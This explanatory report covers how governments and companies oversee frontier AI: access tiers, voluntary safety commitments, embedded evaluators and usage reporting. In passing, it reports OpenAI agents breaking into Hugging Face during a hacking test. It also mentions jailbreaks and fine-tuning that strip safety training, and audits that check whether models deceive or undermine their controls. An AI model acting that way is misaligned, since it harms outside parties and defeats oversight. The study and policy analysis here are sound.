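# Regulating powerful AI tools: visibility into impacts, access, and conditions of use

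## What governments want to know and control, and the means they have

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. Most people use one through a chatbot or other software that sends it their requests. The same model can draft letters, correct code and look for weak points in a computer network, so its maker, unlike the maker of a drug or a lift, cannot describe it by a single purpose. Governments have been working out how to oversee such tools, and most of what they ask the makers falls under three questions.

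Governments have three concerns about powerful AI tools. The first is their impact on society. An education ministry, for example, might want to know how many pupils let a chatbot write their essays and whether those pupils learn less. The second is access, or who may use the tools. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps a hospital's IT staff fix them, but it also helps a ransomware gang break in. The third is the conditions of use, which set out what people may do with the tools. A letting agent may use a chatbot to answer tenants' questions, and the conditions determine whether the agent may also use it to sort applicants by ethnic origin.

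Testing a model provides only limited information about its impacts. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) cites a review of just over 100 AI safety evaluations, which found that no single evaluation could reliably measure a system's effect on society. A tester can measure how often a model's answers are false, but that figure does not show whether a disinformation campaign changed anyone's opinion. Officials therefore also want usage data, meaning records or summaries of what people do with a tool, and incident reports, which are notices that a system caused or nearly caused serious harm.

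### Why the form of release matters

How much control anyone has over a model depends first on how its developer releases it. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company. Users send it text and get text back through a chatbot or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make it work, and run it on their own machines.

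Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can still do after release: monitor use, cap the number of requests, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, update the protections, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models (OpenAI, 2024). A developer can do none of this to a copy of the weights that somebody has downloaded. If the GPT weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI.

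Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring use. A jailbreak, such as a cleverly worded prompt, gets around these safeguards. A host that discovers a jailbreak can patch it, but people who hold the weights don't need one, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. One team that Toh and Jain cite undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Hosting doesn't fully prevent this. Another team removed GPT-4's protections through the service that lets customers adapt the model with their own examples, though the provider can detect and stop such attempts.

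Some developers have tried a middle way between releasing a model's weights openly and keeping them private. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues recount in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

### The means, from promise to shutdown

Fourie notes that policy scholars sort the instruments of government into incentives, regulation and persuasion, or "carrots, sticks and sermons". For frontier models, the instruments mostly range from persuasion to regulation.

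The mildest means is the voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The company takes on the work it promised, and the commitment costs the state almost nothing. It costs users nothing, but they have no way to enforce it if the company changes its mind.

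A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish certain facts or file them with an authority. Companies that sell shares in the United States have long had to disclose their finances. For an AI developer, disclosure takes staff time and carries risks. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, include leaked trade secrets, a damaged reputation and lawsuits among them. They add that a duty to reveal safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously. The state has to employ people who can understand the reports. Users lose little privacy as long as the reports contain only totals.

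Officials with the power to demand information can decide what they want to know. They can ask for documents, inspect premises or order an audit, and the European Union has powers of this kind over general-purpose models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists the high fixed costs of continuous audits among the barriers to new firms. An authority that collects developers' secrets has to pay to protect them, and its records may include users' conversations.

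Vetted access means offering a model, or its riskier abilities, only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Companies also call this trusted access, and researchers call it structured access. The company loses some customers and pays for the checks. Users give up their anonymity, have to wait for a decision, and may be refused. If a public body does the vetting, it needs staff who can judge the applicants.

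Under pre-release review, a government or outside body tests a model before customers get it. The company and its customers have to wait for the tests to finish, and the government needs testers who can keep up with the developers. The US review framework is voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies.

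Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model, or in a stricter version even develop it, until the state agrees. Anderljung and colleagues compare a licence for release with drug approval, and a licence for development with the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States. Bills from late 2026 include both kinds. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit to work on "advanced" AI at all, with 20-year prison sentences for the worst offenders, Wilkins writes in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). Compliance burdens small developers most, and users get new models later. A regulator with less expertise than the firms it supervises may also come to serve their interests, a problem known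 as capture.

The last means is an order to withdraw a model already in use. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under such an order, the company loses income and its users lose a working tool, possibly overnight, and officials may have to decide before they know much. The order does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

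The ranking is rough. A company that chooses to vet its customers is under less compulsion than one required by law to publish.

### What each gain costs

Whichever means a government picks, visibility conflicts with privacy, trade secrets and security. Somebody has to look at what people typed to learn how they use a model, and officials who want to know how a company built it have to hold documents that a rival or a hostile state would like to steal. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators ask only for what they clearly need, limit how long they keep it and let few people read it. These limits reduce the danger but also leave the regulator knowing less.

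Restricting access conflicts with fair access, competition and defence. Screening users stops some criminals, but also students and small firms with no institution to vouch for them. Toh and Jain, who favour restriction, concede that it concentrates capability in fewer hands. The people who protect computer systems also need the same abilities as the people who attack them. In 2024, OpenAI suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an access programme for selected organisations, has a similar rationale.

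Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of an AI tool, including strict terms of use, also hinders good ones. Researchers call this the misuse-use tradeoff. It arises because the harm often depends on context that the developer cannot see. A company's marketing copy and a propagandist's leaflet, for example, may require the same skill and even the same prompt.

Flexible guidelines conflict with enforceable rules. In September 2026 the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Guidelines can follow the technology quickly, whereas Hashim and colleagues say the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. But Fourie warns that relying on unenforceable principles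 leads to "regulatory gifting", in which well-meaning officials reshape regulation to suit those they regulate.

### How companies first restricted their own models

Companies ran into these conflicts years before governments did. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. The company published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the decision as an experiment and acknowledges that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also urges governments to monitor the societal impact of AI more systematically. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out a case for releasing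 the model, a side of the debate that its author thought had so far received little careful attention.

OpenAI then turned to what it called staged release. It published progressively larger versions of GPT-2 and gave partners in AI and security early access to the largest ones, so that people had time to study the effects at each step. After nine months it released the full model. By then, partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72, a small enough difference to favour release. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which was too little to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it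 could not be aware of every threat. That caveat matters because the company could not see what people did with the copies they had downloaded.

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the weights private and let developers apply for access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few organisations could run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting access later. Hosting the model also gave OpenAI information about misuse, and after two years it wrote that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

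In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs drew on such experience in a joint statement. The statement, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), recommends that providers publish rules forbidding material harm and enforce them with request limits, filters, approval of applications and monitoring. It also recommends that they document known weaknesses and publish what they learn about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent supportive comments. The statement is voluntary and sets no deadlines, outside checks or penalties. The pledges that leading companies later made to the US government were also voluntary.

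### The case for going further

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper uses "frontier" more narrowly than usual, for highly capable general-purpose models that could endanger public safety, and bases its argument on three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have improved suddenly, and users keep discovering new ones after release. Second, nobody knows how to make safeguards hold reliably. Third, capabilities spread between developers. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and by that December DeepMind had developed Gopher, which did better on many tests.

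If all this is right, rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals or the police, come too late. The danger may already be in the model before any hospital buys it, and whoever exploits it may be a criminal whom no sector regulator supervises. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want oversight of the developer from training onward. They propose processes for setting safety standards, reporting rules that let regulators see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. They think self-regulation is a useful first step but probably not enough.

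They would license only the riskiest activities, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. They note that researchers dispute whether abilities jump suddenly. They also accept that early rules may lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research and strengthen the leading firms. The last point deserves weight because several of them worked for such firms. Much of their case depends on whether dangerous capabilities emerge. They saw none that met their threshold in 2023. By August 2026, the US government was evaluating new models for national security risk.

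Governments need information to use any of their stronger means of control. Kolt and colleagues argue that reporting should make people aware of the risks, push developers toward safer practice, and give policymakers enough information to respond. Existing collections of reports were incomplete. In 2024, for example, the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm, but it covered only tangible harms and left out near misses.

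Under Kolt and colleagues' plan, developers would report risks, incidents and protective measures to government, independent experts and other developers that also report. To keep trade secrets from competitors, only government would receive details of how a company builds and deploys a model, including usage statistics. Officials would therefore learn a good deal about what people do with AI, while teachers and journalists would depend on whatever companies choose to publish. To overcome developers' reluctance to report, the plan includes legal protection for those who report in good faith and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

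For the question of access, Toh and Jain propose that it should narrow as capability grows. Small teaching models would stay open to anyone, even anonymously. Stronger models for research and business would require registration, with checks that tighten as the models improve. Frontier models would go only to vetted organisations, and their weights would stay private. Four things determine the tier: capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in the field of use (*D*), and declared purpose together with safety record (*S*). Each yields a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest counts:

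*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>(*C*), *T*<sub>A</sub>(*A*), *T*<sub>D</sub>(*D*), *T*<sub>S</sub>(*S*)}

A model sold to schools would therefore still be placed in the top tier if its abilities warranted it. Breadth of access, *X*, runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone) and must not exceed a limit, *X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*). The limit falls as capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*) or consequence (*D*) rises, and increases with demonstrated safety (*S*). Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. Their curve for *B* is only illustrative, so regulators would have to set the actual limit using evaluation methods that Toh and Jain themselves call young. They also expect that weights will leak and that some developers abroad will publish theirs regardless.

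### Five things to look for

Any arrangement of this kind becomes clearer with five questions, and OpenAI's terms for GPT-3 in 2020 make a convenient first case.

- What do officials or the public learn? OpenAI could watch how customers used the model, and outsiders learned what it decided to share.
- Who gets in? Customers whose applications the company had approved, and a very limited number of researchers, although tens of thousands had applied.
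- On what terms? No harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation or spam, and enough limits on an application to keep its own users from misusing it.
- Who decides, and by what published criteria? OpenAI decided. It published questions that its reviewers asked, such as how open-ended and how risky an application was, but no pass mark. Five Democratic senators had a comparable complaint about the US government's review of new models, whose standards they found opaque, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).
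- What follows a breach? OpenAI ended the customer's access, a sanction that works only while the model stays on the company's servers.

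## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

### The White House and Seoul promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about their most powerful models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is short and leaves most of the detail to the companies. It commits them to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", in which staff and outsiders attack the companies' products to find dangerous behaviour. The companies also agree to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety tests, the model's main limitations and its effect on problems such as bias.

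The only promise about access is that companies will restrict unreleased weights to staff "whose job function requires it". Companies remain free to decide which customers may use a model. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company had no commitment to report on a new model slightly less powerful than its rivals' best. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

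In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made further safety commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories now included Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral from France. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to set out the level of risk it considered intolerable. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits the companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below that level.

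The Seoul wording on testing and reporting is looser. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate". They promise public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Each company decides when the exception applies.

### What a safety framework contains

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025. Most start from capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model need stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use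 a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The company tests its models against such thresholds, usually before release and at intervals during training. If a model crosses one, the framework calls for weight security to keep thieves from copying the model and deployment safeguards to keep users from getting at the dangerous ability. If the company cannot put these in place, it is supposed to stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it.

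METR's count records which elements each framework contains, not whether the company follows them. The frameworks' wording also varies considerably. xAI's, for example, lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks, especially biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. They contain no information for an education ministry that wants to know how AI affects pupils' essays.

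Publishing a framework was also the easiest Seoul promise to check, because it had a deadline. Ten months after that deadline, METR's list included ten of the original sixteen signatories, but not IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework at Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Seoul text sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

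### How well companies have kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions about companies' actions and scored all sixteen signatories. A company earned a point for each action that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had taken. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

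Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17% and eleven companies on zero. A company that does not disclose its security arrangements scores the same as one that has none, and some signatories hardly develop models, so a zero does not prove bad security. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

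For governments, the scores on information sharing matter more. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that let its AI Safety Institute test their models. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market those models. Public evidence is not enough to determine how much of this the companies would have done without signing the commitments.

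The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about how they build a model, the model itself and what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found an average of 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the 2025 index scored four companies for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), applied stricter standards to several indicators.

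Firmer evidence of decline comes from companies withholding facts they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI had the best record on the White House promises, yet it came second from last among the six companies that the index has scored every year. A company can evidently keep most of those promises and still be rather opaque. Usage data and social impact were among the areas where companies disclosed least, and the White House text contains no promise to publish figures on use.

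The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored a C or higher on its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

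These grades depend more on judgement than the other two sets of scores do. Each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and several already held strong views about the danger, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The three companies that failed were also among the four that did not answer the institute's survey, so reviewers had less information about them. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The index is more reliable where it compares documents over time. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold.

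### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, under the label "experimental", and within days it opened the model to users of its free app. It did not publish a model card, which reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told the news site TechCrunch in early April that Google had already tested the model for safety, that an experimental release was a way to collect feedback, and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available.

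The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and had little on safety. On 28 April Google published a longer version with results from its tests for dangerous capabilities. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them. The model became generally available in June, so Google kept to the timetable Doshi had described.

In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside experts, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It added that the institute had received the model only after its release in March.

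Whether Google broke its promise depends on terms that neither the White House text nor the Seoul text defines. A model that anyone can use for free is surely a "public release" in the ordinary sense, and by Google's own description this one was significant. But the White House text sets no date for the report. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, but leaves the timing of publication open. Google seems to have defeated the purpose of the promise for about a month, while people used the model without being able to read the main test results, but it arguably complied with the wording. No court or agency was responsible for deciding whether it had. California has since made it a legal requirement to publish such a report by the time of release.

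### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause

A company can also change its commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, originally committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic itself promises a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. It would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

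Anthropic said that its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that no single company could meet some of the highest security standards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors continued would help nobody.

This argument has some merit, because if only the most careful developer stops, the less careful ones determine how fast AI advances. But a pledge to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and officials cannot plan around one that lapses as soon as rivals refuse to match it. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the old commitment.

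The change was probably within the rules. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, and the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, which Anthropic did. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain, since that promise makes no exception for competition. But each company defines intolerable risk for itself, so whether the policy breaks the promise is arguable.

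The weaker pledge came with more published information for outsiders. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that deals with AI automating research. It also listed the differences between the two reviews and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends heavily on how well the company monitors the model, which tests of the model alone do not reveal. Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of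 their hacking skills. The behaviour arose long before outside evaluators would have seen the model.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding White House accord on outside auditors.

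Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic has redacted the report and whether important findings depend on the missing material.

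The first report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have METR's judgement of the redacted evidence but cannot check it. This matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

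OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own controls or those of later models. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team is spending six weeks on site to check whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception.

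These terms appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of that promise. He finds it plausible that the pilot fulfils OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, as the company claims. But OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which shows how a company that has made overlapping promises can choose which one to be judged by.

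Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole idea, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules that apply to accountants would probably require METR to step aside. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which gave METR more freedom to publish than a sceptic might have expected. The objection about power still holds, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation and lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor. It can publish an unwelcome finding but cannot stop a release.

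### The case for voluntary guidelines and its limits

The usual argument for voluntary guidelines is speed. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) argues that binding rules would take time, and that the promises would provide some accountability in the meantime and might serve as a framework for later government action. Events have largely supported this argument. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge, far sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect.

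Guidelines also draw on expertise that governments often lack. METR suggested safety frameworks, companies tried different versions, and lawmakers could see what a workable framework looked like. California's disclosure law now requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds and comply with it, and the EU's Code of Practice has similar provisions. Wang and colleagues add that companies can experiment more freely when they are not trying to minimise their legal risk.

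People who defend voluntary promises as groundwork for regulation see them as temporary. The White House called its commitments text "only a first step" toward binding obligations. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called the promises valuable but insisted that they must lead to binding regulation.

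Vague wording is the easiest fault in voluntary commitments to fix. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements, and Wang and colleagues cite ambiguous promises as a core reason. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Wang and colleagues recommend that each promise state its goal and what would count as proof, and suggest that companies report on their progress after, say, six months, all of which can be done without legislation.

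Getting companies to participate is a harder problem. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the original signatories in Seoul, and neither answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The transparency index team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, and it had to gather the information itself for six of those. Officials who rely on voluntary disclosure will learn least from the less open companies, which may be the ones they have most reason to worry about.

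Little happens to a company that breaks a voluntary commitment, though bad publicity has some effect. After the first transparency index in 2023 showed how little developers disclosed, 14 companies submitted reports for the next edition, and all those assessed in both years published something new. But the gains did not last, and the information was often easy to provide. A bad score embarrasses a company, but the company can weigh that embarrassment against the expense of better security or a delayed launch.

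Competition gives companies more reason to weaken their voluntary commitments, and better drafting cannot remove that pressure. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for a possible pause in frontier development, but only if others stopped too, as the Future of Life Institute notes. They did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide. Each company can plausibly say that it would do more if the others did. A law that bound competitors at the same time would ease the fear of falling behind, but only among the companies it covered.

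## Company reports on how people use AI tools

In August 2024, outsiders could test the capabilities of leading AI models but could not see how people used them. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, called this the "use case information gap". Unlike many social media posts, chatbot conversations are private, and only the company can study them in bulk. In 2024, for example, researchers found that leading chatbots gave wrong answers about US elections, and Google soon stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Outsiders did not know how many people had been asking these questions, so they could not judge whether the change did more to prevent misinformation or to keep voters from useful answers.

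*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that none shared any information about usage trends.

Anthropic described Clio, its tool for analysing conversations, in December 2024, and it now publishes a regular report called the Anthropic Economic Index. OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT in 2025 and now posts monthly figures on a website called Signals. In August 2026, Anthropic released the first results of studies that outside researchers had designed. Companies publish this information voluntarily, and each decides what to count.

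### How Clio works

Anthropic wanted to measure how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company used its own models to read them instead.

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations, which happens to include the pupil's.
2. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so the answer might be "write a school essay on a Shakespeare play", without the pupil's name or school.
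3. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and sorts the answers into groups, or clusters. The pupil's request joins other requests for literature essays.
4. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
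6. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. Anthropic's definition of private includes facts about a village of 100 people or a business of 15.
7. Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings. Analysts see the headings, summaries and totals, but not the conversations.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so large developers can easily afford this kind of analysis.

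The results depend heavily on how the analyst words the questions. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault even in those that went well, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option. Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can check the clusters against the conversations.

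OpenAI also has models sort messages without a person reading them, but it protects the published figures with differential privacy, which means adding small random errors to the totals. Take a set of messages *D*, and the same set with one message added or removed, *D′*. For any range of published results *R*, the method *M* guarantees that

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *R*] + δ

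For the first version of Signals, OpenAI set ε to 2 and δ to one divided by the number of messages sampled users sent in the period. Since *e*² is about 7.4, a single message can make a given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ, which limits what anyone can infer about that message. But the guarantee applies to messages rather than people, so it is weaker for someone who has written hundreds of messages on the same subject.

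### What the published figures include and leave out

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who include OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, tracks ChatGPT use from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*. About 30% of use was for work. People asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and wanted ChatGPT to produce something in 40%. The remaining 11% were mostly personal reflection and play. Three quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing.

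OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the figures to September 2026. OpenAI (2026) reports that the balance between work and other uses followed past trends in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the fastest-growing use was making and analysing images and other media, which reached 7.8% of messages.

Both the study and Signals cover only consumer accounts. Signals also leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understate business and technical use. The first version included only accounts whose users gave their age as 18 or over, so an education ministry could not use it to learn about younger pupils.

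The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) samples conversations every day, whereas earlier editions used seven-day samples. Daily sampling can detect short-lived changes. For example, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. These figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks. Conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). The main report does not give the total number of conversations used to calculate these shares.

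Documents and reports made up 21% of what Claude produced for coursework, and explanations made up 20%. The education ministry would learn from this that students use Claude both to produce text and to understand things, but not how many handed in the text as their own or whether they learned less.

The Index covers business use better than OpenAI's consumer figures do, because it includes requests that other software sends directly to Anthropic's API. Those requests come mostly from businesses, according to Anthropic (2026). The Index leaves out requests that reach Claude through another company's cloud service. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can report on its rivals' users or on people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

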